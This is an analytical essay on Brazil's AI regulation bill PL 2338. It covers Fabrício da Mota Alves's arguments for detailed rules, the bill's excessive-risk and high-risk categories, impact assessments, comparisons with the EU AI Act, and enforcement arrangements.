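# Fabrício da Mota Alves on risk classification in Brazil's AI bill PL 2338

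## His part in the bill and his case for detailed rules

Fabrício da Mota Alves is a Brazilian lawyer who served on the Commission of Jurists, the expert group that wrote a draft AI law for the Senate in 2022. That draft was the basis for PL (*projeto de lei*, or bill) 2338/2023, a bill in Brazil's Congress to regulate artificial intelligence. Under the bill, the duties of a company or public body increase with the harm its AI system could do to people. Alves has since argued publicly that an AI law needs detailed rules, and that vague ones leave too much to interpretation.

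He came to the subject from data protection. At a Senate hearing in October 2023, he recalled working as an adviser during the debates that led to the General Data Protection Law of 2018, Brazil's counterpart to the European GDPR (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). He was then a member of the National Data Protection Council, which advises the national data protection authority (ANPD), and had told the jurists a year earlier that he represented one of the two houses of Congress there. In June 2024, a member of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, named "Dr. Fabrício Mota" among those helping to update the judiciary's own rules on AI (Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). He is also one of the four editors of *Inteligência Artificial* (Bioni, Alves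 and colleagues, 2026), a legal collection published by Forense, and co-wrote its chapter on enforcement.

### How the bill came about

The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had already passed PL 21/2020, a shorter AI bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck that consisted mainly of principles and guidelines. When it reached the Senate, two other AI bills were pending there. In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up the Commission of Jurists to draft one text that could replace all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member who presents the group's text and is responsible for it.

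The commission worked from March to December 2022. It held twelve public hearings with 54 speakers and an international seminar with 24 more, received 103 written submissions and produced a final report of over 900 pages. Senator Eduardo Gomes, later the Senate's rapporteur for the bill, gave these figures in an opinion included in the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024). Alves chaired the meeting of 29 April 2022, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). One of that day's panels dealt with the grading of risks, but in his opening remarks Alves only read out the programme and gave the floor to the moderators.

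Five subgroups drafted the text, one of them covering risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment. Alves did not coordinate any of them, but Mendes thanked him and several others for taking a very active part in the discussions and the writing. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), she stressed at the last working meeting, on 1 December 2022, that the members had agreed on the text unanimously. Alves therefore shares responsibility for the whole draft, including the risk categories, though the minutes of that meeting do not attribute any particular clause to him.

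Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338 in May 2023. Article 1 of *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) gives its aims as protecting fundamental rights and ensuring safe and reliable systems. A temporary Senate committee then took up all the AI bills together, heard 83 more speakers and went through four versions by Gomes. The Senado Federal record of the bill lists amendments 240 to 242 under 10 December 2024, the day the Senate passed it. In his preface to the Forense book, Pacheco places the resulting bill between Europe's long and rigid law and the short, permissive rules of Texas.

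The bill has moved slowly in the Chamber. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee but put off the vote in June 2026. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the text was still in preparation and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November 2026, after the elections, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still treated the bill as pending in the Chamber. If the deputies change the Senate's text, it goes back to the Senate.

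### Rights and risks

Lawyers distinguish two ways of regulating AI, and PL 2338 uses both. Risk-based regulation starts from the system and sets rules according to how badly its use could go wrong. Mendes told the senators that facial recognition that can send someone to prison should face stricter rules than a spam filter because it is far more dangerous. The risk depends on the use rather than the technique. Bruno Bioni, another member of the commission and the founder of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, pointed out that much the same technology can screen job applications or run a website's chatbot. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, had made the same point to the jurists in 2022 by contrasting a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm with a driverless car in the street.

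Rights-based regulation gives the people affected by a system rights they can invoke before a regulator or a court, such as the right to know that they are dealing with a machine, to have a decision explained and to contest it. The commission's draft gave these rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk. It also banned a few uses as excessive risk and attached extra duties to a longer list of high-risk uses.

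The risk-based and rights-based approaches each cover a gap in the other. A law that only graded risks would leave people with few rights to invoke if a supposedly harmless system treated them badly, while one that only granted rights would regulate spam filters as strictly as police cameras. The drawback of combining them is that developers have to keep track of two sets of obligations. Bioni called reconciling the two approaches a difficult equation and said the bill tried to sketch its outlines.

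### The speech of 17 October 2023

All five speakers at the hearing had sat on the commission, and Alves came second, after Mendes. He left the risk categories to her. His subject was the more basic one of whether Brazil should have a detailed AI law at all, and he began with the rivalry that he saw growing between PL 21/2020 and PL 2338. He thought it mistaken to call either bill better or worse than the other. Bismarck had written for the needs of his moment, the Chamber had developed his text, and the jurists had worked on top of it and improved it. (That last claim is hard to square with the refusal to rank them: if the jurists improved the text, theirs is the better one.)

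His first premise was that the need to regulate AI was no longer in dispute, and that only how to regulate it remained to be decided. Specialists, including developers of the technology, had pointed out the risks, and the Chamber had declared that it wanted a law by its vote on PL 21/2020.

The vote is weaker evidence than Alves took it to be. Deputies who approved a short law of principles agreed to have some law, and may well have agreed because it required little of anyone. Three years after the speech, the Chamber has yet to vote on the detailed version. Gomes, in his 2024 opinion, acknowledged that some people still argued for no regulation or for a moratorium on the debate, though he counted them as a minority. But Alves's premise described opinion in the Senate well enough, since the Senate passed the bill fourteen months after the speech.

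The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the federal government, posed a more awkward challenge. While monitoring the national AI strategy, it examined the bills in Congress and warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. It favoured rules that are flexible and easy to revise. The TCU thus accepted that AI needs rules but questioned how much regulation was needed and when, which were the questions Alves wanted to debate. Gomes relayed the warning in two sentences, without the court's evidence, so it is hard to say how much it should count against a bill that reserves its heaviest duties for a limited set of uses.

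Alves then addressed those who wanted a *lei principiológica*, a law of principles. He found the demand curious because the jurists' text already has principles, foundations and guidelines. Bioni, who spoke after him, made a fuller case that principles need detailed rules to be effective. He argued that a ban on discrimination achieves nothing unless people also have the means to detect it, such as explanations, transparency and impact assessments.

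That is right as far as it goes, but critics of the bill can accept it. They complain that PL 2338 is too detailed and that its governance rules could hold back investment, as Juliano Maranhão of the University of São Paulo summarized later in the hearing. Few of them would say it lacks principles. To answer them, Alves offered a reason for thinking that principles alone do worse.

Mota Alves wanted detailed rules because of how Brazilian courts interpret laws. He said that courts do not interpret even a clearly written law as it reads, because social, economic and legal context affects their interpretation. He added that Congress has often had to adjust after judges reviewed its measures against the constitution. He concluded that the AI law should be as robust and comprehensive as possible, to give society better tools for demanding that it be applied and to avoid leaving "a rather dangerous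 margin of interpretation".

This is the weakest step in the speech. If judges depart from clear laws, drafting them might seem a waste of effort. Alves needs to show that judges stray less from a detailed text than from a vague one, and he gave no case or figure to support that. The claim is plausible for everyday interpretation. A judge deciding whether a bank owed a customer an explanation has less room if the statute grants a right to one than if it merely commends transparency, and the customer has a clause to cite. The claim is much less plausible for constitutional review, the example he chose. A court can strike down or rewrite a provision that conflicts with the constitution however precise it is, and a longer statute has more provisions to challenge.

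Judicial reinterpretation therefore weakens the case for detail but does not defeat it. Even if a detailed law binds the highest courts only loosely, it is still a useful tool for the people who invoke it and for the officials and companies who apply it long before a judge sees it. Maranhão was content to leave at least one question to judges. He thought the law should wait for case law to develop before settling who counts as the author when a work is made with AI.

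Alves's fourth premise was that developers need to know what parameters an AI system must meet and should not have to proceed at random. He argued that regulation sets those parameters in advance, which makes systems safer and more reliable. He extended the point to ethics, saying that without a common reference, each sector and each regulator would apply its own standard.

He could have cited industry in support here. At the hearing he chaired in April 2022, Rosilda Prates, the head of P&D Brasil, had said that companies need predictability and guidance about how far the technology may go. Her colleague Camargo asked for clear rules on liability and for penalties defined in advance, and praised the data protection law for having them. He also warned that too many obligations on low-risk industrial uses could cause economic damage. So the companies they represented wanted detailed rules,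 but mainly for riskier uses. Detailed rules also help only companies that know about them, and Thiago Sombra, the last speaker in 2023, reported a perception that Brazilian start-ups did not yet understand well what the bill could mean for them.

Senator Marcos Pontes opened the hearing by warning that a very restrictive law could be out of date the day after its publication, because the technology changes so fast. Alves praised this point and said the great challenge was to combine legal certainty with room for innovation. He also said that the parameters may come from the legislator or from the regulator, which suggests a partial answer, since a regulator's rules are easier to change than a statute. Bioni made the same case for the risk categories, which the bill allows to be revised with the participation of companies, civil society and academics.

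But when a parameter moves from the statute to the regulator, developers can no longer find it in the law, and it can change after they have built their products. If enough parameters move, the arrangement starts to resemble the flexible, iterative approach that the TCU recommended. Alves did not say which matters belong in the statute and which can wait for the regulator, and he and the bill's moderate critics would have to agree on that to settle much of their disagreement.

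Maranhão thought neither bill had specific rules to address what actually holds back investment in Brazil. Supporters of PL 21/2020 said that detailed rules would scare investors away, while supporters of PL 2338 said that vague ones would. Developing a large foundation model, a general system on which others build applications, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Brazil might have a chance with models for Portuguese, but public bodies lack flexible ways to commission AI, and the law limits cooperation between public universities and industry. Maranhão wanted rules on procurement, the use of public funds and partnerships, which he recalled the commission had discussed but left out. He saw the bill's provision for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, as only a first signal.

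This is all consistent with Alves's claim, which was only that clear rules and economic development can go together. But it shows that the level of detail in the rules may matter little for investment compared with money and procurement law. The case for detailed rules is stronger when it is based on protecting people and giving developers legal certainty than when it is based on growth.

He closed by saying that laws mature through debate. When Brazilians first discussed a data protection law in the early 2000s, their level of understanding was quite different from what it was in 2018. He had kept the papers that various industries submitted, and could see their technical arguments improve between 2015 and 2018. He said the same was happening with AI. The subject was so new, he added, that anyone who claimed to be able to regulate it was badly mistaken, and society was still building the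 proposal.

Data protection took some fifteen years to go from first discussions to a law. Alves concluded from this that it is better to keep a full text under discussion and improve it. An advocate of waiting could argue from the same history that, if nobody yet knows how to regulate AI, a short law that Congress can add to later looks more prudent. Bioni's account of the data protection law supports Alves. Bioni said debate had stalled until the participants accepted one bill as their starting point, and only then could companies, academics and civil society refine it.

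The hearing gave mixed evidence on whether that was happening. Gomes complained that the jurists' report had drawn many warnings but no concrete proposals for changing it. He had recently spent five minutes with a critic of the report who could not tell him what the solution was.

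## How the bill sorts AI systems into excessive and high risk

In his known public statements, Alves does not go through the risk categories one by one, discuss what belongs on each list or compare them with the European model. In his 2023 speech he left the categories to Mendes. The Senate held a hearing on risk classification on 1 July 2024, and Alves was not among the eight guests on its published agenda. The scheme is therefore best read as the commission's joint work, which Congress then changed.

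The bill puts all uses that are neither excessive risk nor high risk in a third level with lighter obligations. The EU AI Act has four levels because it separates systems that have only transparency obligations, such as chatbots, from those with minimal risk.

Here, "the 2023 text" is the bill as Pacheco introduced it, and "the 2024 text" is the rewritten version that Gomes proposed to the Senate committee in late 2024, in *Complementação de Voto*. The Senate made further changes before the bill reached the Chamber. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for deputies by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, shows some of these changes by quoting the Chamber's version of several articles. The lists may change again, since the Chamber has 37 other proposals attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA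 e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

### Excessive risk

Article 14 of the 2023 text banned three uses of AI. The first was using subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their health or safety, and the second was exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same end. The third ban stopped public authorities from giving people a universal score, based on their social behaviour or personality, to decide their access to goods, services and public policies. It covered only "illegitimate or disproportionate" scoring, so an authority could argue that its own scheme was legitimate and proportionate.

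Article 13 of the 2024 text keeps these bans, extends them to development and drops the word "subliminal", so that open manipulation counts too. It adds bans on autonomous weapons, systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that predict from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. The weapons ban doesn't cover systems developed and used solely for national defence, because Article 1 exempts them. The ban on crime prediction overlaps with Article 14, which classifies profiling by administrative authorities to predict offences as only high risk, so an inspection agency's system for such profiling would fall under both articles.

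Gomes wanted the ban on child abuse material to apply whatever the developer intended. The Chamber's version puts that ban back among those on systems made "with the purpose of" causing a listed harm. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that purpose is hard to prove, and that a tool that can generate such images would be legal as long as nobody built it for that. The wording supports the objection, though the same article requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems.

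The hardest case is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. Under Article 15 of the 2023 text, the police could use it continuously in public places only if Congress passed a separate law specifically allowing it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. The case also had to involve a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress.

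The 2024 text moves live identification to the list of bans and then makes four exceptions:

- criminal investigations and proceedings, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable signs of the suspect's involvement and no other means of proof, except for minor offences;
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years' imprisonment, with immediate notice to a judge;
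- the recapture of fugitives and the execution of arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders.

For the police, the 2024 text is looser than the 2023 text, although it looks stricter. They no longer need a further federal law, and only the exception for investigations expressly requires a judge to approve the scanning beforehand. The exception for warrants could justify checking every passer-by against a list of wanted people, as long as the use is proportionate and strictly necessary. The new text is stricter for private companies because the 2023 article covered only public security, and the 2024 ban has no such limit. On its wording, a shopping centre could not identify its visitors in real time.

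The coalition argues that the exceptions legalise most of what Brazilian police forces already do, and that the bill does not specify which risk level or safeguards apply to these permitted uses. The second claim is partly right. The 2024 high-risk list mentions biometric systems only for recognising emotions, but Article 22 separately requires an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification. The coalition's own amendment would remove all the exceptions but limit the ban to "public security purposes", so the ban would again not cover the shopping centre. Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete the ban. Gomes refused because false matches harm marginalised groups most, which is also an argument against his exceptions.

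Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans live remote identification only when it is used for law enforcement. It makes exceptions for searching for certain victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in a closed list of serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each case. The jurists' draft was closer to the EU act on live remote identification than the Senate's later text is. Article 5 also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with medical and safety exceptions, whereas Brazil's 2024 text treats it as high risk.

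### High risk

High-risk uses are legal, but they can seriously affect someone's safety, rights or opportunities. Article 17 of the 2023 text listed fourteen, and Article 14 of the 2024 text lists thirteen. Both lists include critical infrastructure, access to essential services, emergency calls and border control. The table shows the entries that changed most, along with hiring, which hardly changed.

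| Use | 2023 text | 2024 text | EU AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and managing workers | High risk | High risk, without the allocation of tasks | High risk (Annex III) |
| Credit scoring | High risk | Not listed | High risk (Annex III), except fraud detection |
| Education | High risk in general, including admission, assessment and monitoring | Only decisive use in admission or academic progress, and monitoring other than for security | Admission, assessment and exam monitoring (Annex III) |
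| Health | All applications | Help with diagnosis and procedures, if the risk to people is relevant | Mainly through product safety law (Article 6) |
| Biometrics | All identification systems | Emotion recognition | Remote identification, emotion recognition and sensitive categorisation (Annex III) |
| Content recommendation | Not listed | Large-scale systems that maximise engagement, if they endanger rights | Not listed |

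Most of the changes narrow the list. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) was already asking the Senate that spring to restore part of the original list. In its later briefing, the coalition asks for credit scoring to be restored because studies have found that such systems discriminate unfairly, and because people who cannot get credit struggle to exercise other rights. It also asks the deputies to "re-include" content recommendation, which implies that the Senate dropped it before the bill reached the Chamber. Credit scoring might still qualify as high risk if a regulator treated credit as an essential private service, but a bank could no longer tell that from the list.

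The 2024 text also excludes any system that performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the decision. Article 6 of the EU act has a similar exception, but it does not apply to systems that profile people. Mecias de Jesus proposed going further by exempting court systems under human supervision. Gomes reasonably rejected this because supervisors may trust a system's output too much to question it.

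The 2024 text is not always precisely drafted. For example, its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety devices only if they are *not* decisive for the functioning of an essential service, which seems backwards.

Brazilian companies that also sell in Europe face EU duties for Annex III systems whose start date may change. The EU act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

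### The preliminary assessment

In both texts, the company or public body behind an AI system makes the first decision about its risk category. Article 13 of the 2023 text required suppliers to assess the level of risk of any AI system before putting it on the market or into service, and to keep a record if they concluded that the risk was not high. The authority could reclassify the system after giving notice. If the system turned out to be high risk, the supplier had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and adopt the other safeguards, and could face penalties if the original assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

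The assessment is no longer compulsory for most systems under the Senate text, though summaries disagree on this. Under Article 12 of the 2024 text, a developer, distributor or user organisation *poderá* ("may") carry one out. The assessment counts as good practice and brings benefits such as priority in conformity assessment. The version quoted by the coalition uses the same verb. But Article 29 uses *deverá* ("must") for developers of general-purpose and generative AI, who have to identify the expected levels of risk, including systemic risk. The authorities can also demand an assessment from anyone.

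Other articles in effect require some preliminary assessments, even though the bill makes them optional. Developers of high-risk systems must share their preliminary assessments with the authorities, and public bodies must publish theirs for high-risk systems, so both must first carry one out.

Gomes's reasons for making the preliminary assessment voluntary do not fit together well. In the same document, he rejected an amendment to delete the assessment because he considered it important for classifying risk. He presented the change as partial acceptance of an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, but by his own summary, she had asked on this point for an easier way to accept analyses by foreign authorities.

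If a company misclassifies its system, the authority can still reclassify it, now after hearing the company's defence, and can order an impact assessment if it gives reasons. Article 12 no longer mentions penalties for a false or incomplete preliminary assessment. The high-risk duties apply whether or not the company did a preliminary assessment, but a company that suspects the result would be unwelcome has less reason to do one.

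The coalition wants to restore the duty and let sector regulators waive it for small firms and start-ups. It argues that this would not hinder innovation, since the bill already exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption addresses the concern about laboratories, but the waiver matters more for a small company with a finished product.

The EU AI Act falls between the two Brazilian versions. It does not require a preliminary assessment of every AI system, but under Article 6, a provider who considers a system listed in Annex III harmless must document why.

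### One model, two uses

Suppose a company uses one language model for both of Bioni's examples, screening job applicants and answering questions on its website.

Under the 2023 text, the model's supplier had to include both intended uses in its preliminary assessment. Article 17 listed applicant screening as high risk but did not list the chatbot, so for the chatbot the supplier only had to document that it was not high risk and meet the general duties. People affected by either system could ask for an explanation.

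Under the 2024 text, the model's developer must still assess the uses it can reasonably expect. The employer may assess its own use but does not have to. Screening remains high risk under Article 14 unless the model only does a limited task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The chatbot remains outside the list, but it would count as high risk if, for example, the company were a health insurer and used it to decide who qualified for an essential service. If the employer bought the model as a chatbot and turned it into a screening tool, Article 18 would treat the employer as the developer because it had changed the system's purpose.

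The label also matters more to the people the system affects, because the 2024 text reserves the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review for high-risk systems. A rejected job applicant has these rights, while a customer whom a chatbot misleads has the right to know that it is a machine, along with the general rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The result under the EU AI Act is much the same, since Annex III lists the filtering of job applications as high-risk and the chatbot only has to disclose that it is a machine.

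### Adding uses to the lists

Because a list written in 2022 would miss uses that appeared later, Article 18 of the 2023 text let the competent authority add uses to both the excessive-risk and high-risk lists if they met at least one of nine criteria. These included the number of people affected, harm to a vulnerable group, damage that is hard to reverse and a system too opaque to supervise. Before adding a use, the authority had to consult the sector's regulator and the public, hold a public hearing and analyse the regulatory impact.

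Article 15 of the 2024 text lets the SIA, the proposed network of regulators, add new uses to the high-risk list, but new bans would need a new law. There are now eleven criteria for adding a use, including risks to freedom of expression and to children's development. Sector regulators take the lead in their own markets and can publish lists of uses that do not count as high risk. Public participation and an impact analysis remain compulsory.

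Gomes accepted an amendment by Senator Izalci Lucas to remove the criterion of large-scale use, on the ground that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data. This was a poor reason, because the 2023 criterion concerned how many people a system affects, over what area and for how long, which doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

Bioni supported open lists partly because they can keep up with technology. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), the hearing transcript, he also argues that broad participation in reclassification makes it harder for one interest to capture the regulator. He conceded that the bill could explain better how the regulator must account for its decisions. His argument about participation fits updates to the lists, which require consultation, better than the reclassification of a single company's system, for which the 2023 text required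 only notice.

In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, her slides for the July 2024 hearing, the lawyer Patricia Peck argued for certainty. She pointed out that AI investments are long-term and that a company cannot know whether the authority will later move its system into a stricter category. She also thought the bans were too loosely worded. Under Gomes's later text, which addresses part of her concern, regulators that add a use must provide a transition period and may not impose abnormal or excessive burdens. A company can also petition them to confirm that its system is not high risk.

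Others wanted to stop regulators from adding any new high-risk uses to the list, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. By the coalition's account, the Chamber's version kept that power. In November 2025, CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, called for keeping and strengthening the bill's risk classifications.

A closed list would give companies certainty but wouldn't protect people harmed by uses that nobody foresaw, and Congress has been slow to pass an AI law. An open list with consultation and a transition period seems better, and companies may learn more from a regulator's detailed list than from a phrase in a statute. But an open list moves the bill away from the kind of law that Alves defended. Gomes rejected one amendment, on public-sector AI, because such prescriptive rules went against the text's "more principles-based" approach, whereas a year earlier Alves had been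 responding to people who wanted a law of principles.

Gomes also presented this flexibility as a departure from Europe's precautionary approach, and Pacheco made a similar claim in his preface to the Forense book. The EU act supports this claim only in part. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas, and only if the risk at least equals that of uses already listed. Brazil's regulators would be freer to add uses, which is hardly less precautionary. The bill's lists also draw a good deal on European text. The 2023 entry on analysing crime data follows the Commission's 2021 proposal almost word for word. The EU later dropped that entry, but Brazil's 2024 text keeps it.

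### How many systems would be high risk

The burden the bill imposes depends on how many systems count as high risk. The research institute ITS Rio classified 110 Brazilian AI applications under Gomes's draft of June 2024, and its study *100 IA* (2024) found that 38 of them, or 35%, were potentially high risk. The European study that inspired it, by the German initiative appliedAI, had put the figure at 18%, and the European Commission's impact assessment had put it at 10%. ITS Rio concluded that Brazil was about to place a heavy burden on a third of its potential AI market.

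The researchers gathered their sample by asking companies in various sectors, with help from the Brazilian AI association Abria, and by searching Brazilian publications. They acknowledge that the sample does not reflect the market's real proportions. Health made up 42% of it, farming 25% and education 16%, while the European sample leaned towards marketing, customer service and human resources. Health also accounted for 17 of the 38 high-risk systems, but this does not explain the whole gap. If those were the only high-risk health applications, about a third of the remaining sample would still be high risk.

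A bigger problem for the comparison is that the two studies treated doubtful cases differently. ITS Rio counted systems that were *potentially* high risk. The European study's 18% covered only clear cases, and it left another 40% of its systems unclassified because the rules were too uncertain. If it had included doubtful cases, Europe's share could have been well above Brazil's.

The study is more useful on the draft's wording. ITS Rio compares a system that calculates radiation doses for cancer patients with one that helps doctors keep up with the literature. Both could count as helping with "diagnosis and medical procedures", though the first is plainly more dangerous. The draft already limited the entry to relevant risks to people's physical and mental integrity, which ought to separate the two, but a developer would have to guess how a regulator reads "relevant". ITS Rio found similar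 doubts about personalised teaching and school administration. Gomes's later text settles much of the doubt about education by limiting that entry mainly to decisive uses.

Five of the thirteen high-risk categories, including border control and crime data analysis, matched nothing in the sample. ITS Rio took this to mean that the categories do not reflect the Brazilian market. It favoured a more flexible, sector-based approach like Britain's, where regulators can test medical software under supervision before deciding its risk level. But governments are the customers for border and policing systems, so a sample gathered largely through industry contacts could easily miss those systems.

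## Impact assessments and enforcement

Once a system is classified as high risk, the companies and public bodies responsible for it must document it, test it, guard against discrimination and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. In the assessment, they examine how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and set out measures to prevent, reduce or reverse any harm.

Article 14 of the 2024 text lists AI systems that help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits as high risk. If a federal agency buys one, the software company, as developer, must log how the system operates and test its safety. The agency must check the results for accuracy and unlawful discrimination, and record how much human supervision contributed to them. Because it is a public body, it must also record who used the system, for which case and why, and give claimants an explanation and a review by an official.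 Article 18 requires only "reasonable efforts" on the general duties, and sector regulators can relax or waive some of them.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

The 2023 text required an impact assessment when the preliminary assessment found a high risk. Article 25 of the 2024 text requires one whenever the system or its use is high risk, a change that became necessary once the preliminary assessment was voluntary. Senator Laércio Oliveira's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* proposed keeping the old trigger and binding only suppliers and developers. Under that version, the software company would have had to assess the welfare system, but the agency, which knows the claimants, would not.

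Article 25 binds only developers and deployers that put a system on the market, so by itself it doesn't cover an agency that buys or builds a system to process its own claims. Article 20 probably closes this gap, because it requires everyone responsible for a high-risk system to follow the whole chapter on governance. Article 22 also implies that public bodies carry out assessments, but naming them in Article 25 would be safer.

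The draft by the commission of jurists was stricter about who carries out the assessment. According to *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais* (Lemos, Buarque and colleagues, 2023), a guide by the Brasília research centre LAPIN, it required assessors with technical, scientific and legal knowledge who could work independently. It also required the authority to specify when assessors had to come from outside the supplier. The 2024 articles on the assessment contain neither requirement.

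The 2024 text prescribes much less content for impact assessments than the draft did. The draft set out four stages (preparing, identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring) and a list of minimum contents. Assessors had to record the known and foreseeable risks, the benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm and the number of people it could affect. They also had to explain the system's logic, report the results of tests, especially for discrimination, and justify any risk that remained. If the harm could be irreversible, they had to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The 2024 text requires assessments to cover the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures against the risks and how effective those measures are, so regulators will have to specify the rest.

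The LAPIN guide suggests what a thorough assessment would involve. The agency would first describe the system, check that its purpose is lawful and decide whether outsiders should take part. It would then look for risks, such as the system wrongly refusing people with irregular work records more often than others, and for possible safeguards, such as letting only a caseworker refuse a claim. Next, it would consider whether faster decisions justify the remaining risk, consult a supervisory authority if that risk was high, and document and publish the result.

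The 2024 text has no general duty to consult a regulator before launch. A stricter rule applies to public bodies, which must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in the assessment. But the public body itself would initially judge whether it had reduced them enough.

Both texts require the assessment to continue throughout the system's life. The 2024 text requires an update at least whenever the system changes significantly. The ANPD sets general criteria for how often to update, and sector regulators set their own for their markets. A company that discovers a serious unexpected risk after launch must immediately tell the authorities, the other companies in the supply chain and, where necessary, the people affected.

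Public participation has become less certain. The 2023 text required consultation of interested parties, at least in simplified form, when an assessment was updated, and it let the authority ask for affected groups to take part in the assessment itself. Under the 2024 text, regulators decide when participation is necessary and when a simplified form is enough. Gomes wrote in his summary of the changes that participation would take place *a posteriori*, but Article 25 does not specify the timing. If claimants are heard only after the agency has launched the system, they can help correct it but have little influence on whether the agency uses it.

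Both texts require the conclusions of impact assessments to be public, subject to trade secrets. The 2023 text specified the minimum to be published, including the system's purpose, the measures against risk and the remaining risk. The 2024 text leaves this to regulation. Its Article 44 creates a public database of the published documents, and sector regulators may run their own if the formats are compatible. The wording on the database was changed on the day of the vote, according to the Senado Federal record.

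In his final opinion to the committee, Gomes said he had partly accepted ten amendments by six senators to remove "excessive" requirements from the impact assessment. He rejected four other amendments on the two assessments because he had already relaxed the rules considerably out of respect for economic freedom.

### How it differs from the data protection report and the EU assessment

Brazil's data protection law already provides for an impact report, and Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Both overlap with the impact assessment in PL 2338, but the three apply to different organisations.

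| | Algorithmic impact assessment (2024 text) | Data protection impact report (Brazil's 2018 law) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act as adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to their role | The organisation that decides how to use personal data, when the ANPD orders a report | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems |
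| When | Before release, then throughout the system's life | On the ANPD's order | Before first use, with updates if the circumstances change |
| Subject | Positive and negative effects on fundamental rights | Risks from processing personal data | Risks to the people affected by the planned use |
| Disclosure | Conclusions public, subject to trade secrets | No general duty to publish, but the ANPD can ask public bodies to do so | Results go to the market surveillance authority, and public authorities register a summary |

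The data protection report is too narrow to replace the algorithmic one. As Lemos and colleagues point out, AI systems also use non-personal data and can do harm beyond privacy violations. In the welfare example, a data protection report would cover why the agency combines tax and employment records and how it keeps them secure. But the agency could handle the records lawfully and still refuse benefits to people who qualify for them. The 2024 text lets an organisation that needs both documents prepare them together.

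The EU assessment covers fewer organisations than the Brazilian one. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI doesn't have to carry it out, although the system is high risk. The system is still examined, because the EU act gives its provider other duties, including risk management and technical documentation. Brazil's bill uses the same assessment for developers and deployers. A welfare agency would have to assess its system under either law, and the public would see a summary of the assessment in the EU and its conclusions in Brazil.

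### Who enforces the rules

Alves and Victor Marcel Pinheiro wrote the chapter "Os mecanismos de enforcement no Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023" ("The enforcement mechanisms in Bill 2338/2023") for the Forense collection. The bill's main enforcement provisions are in Chapter IX of the 2024 text.

The 2023 text left the government to choose the authority that would enforce the law. The ANPD wanted a leading role, and argued in *PL 2338* (2024), its contribution to the Senate committee, that it already protected a right that cuts across the public and private sectors. The 2024 text makes the ANPD the coordinator of the SIA but does not place it above the other regulators. Sector agencies write specific rules, carry out inspections and impose penalties in their own markets. The ANPD issues general rules, including binding ones on how to carry out an impact assessment, and directly regulates economic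 activities that have no regulator. The text gives this residual role to the ANPD, not to the whole SIA as Brasil de Fato reported.

Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete the residual power, which they considered an undue concentration of authority. Gomes kept it but clarified that it fills a gap and does not overlap with other agencies' powers. He was right, since companies in unregulated markets would otherwise have duties that no agency enforced.

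Welfare does not fit this division well. Paying benefits is hardly an "economic activity", so the ANPD's residual power may not cover the welfare agency. The definition of a sector authority also includes regulators of government activity, so the government could name a ministry, but that ministry might then supervise a system that its own programme depends on. The ANPD could at least demand information from the agency and order an audit.

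The arrangement is still under discussion. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) sent the Chamber proposed amendments, with about three pages on risk categories and some twenty on the SIA. In a separate legal opinion, Data Privacy Brasil examines how the ANPD's residual power fits with its power to set parameters for sector agencies. The researcher Dora Kaufman also called for revising the division of functions, in slides for the Chamber's committee posted on the Câmara dos Deputados website.

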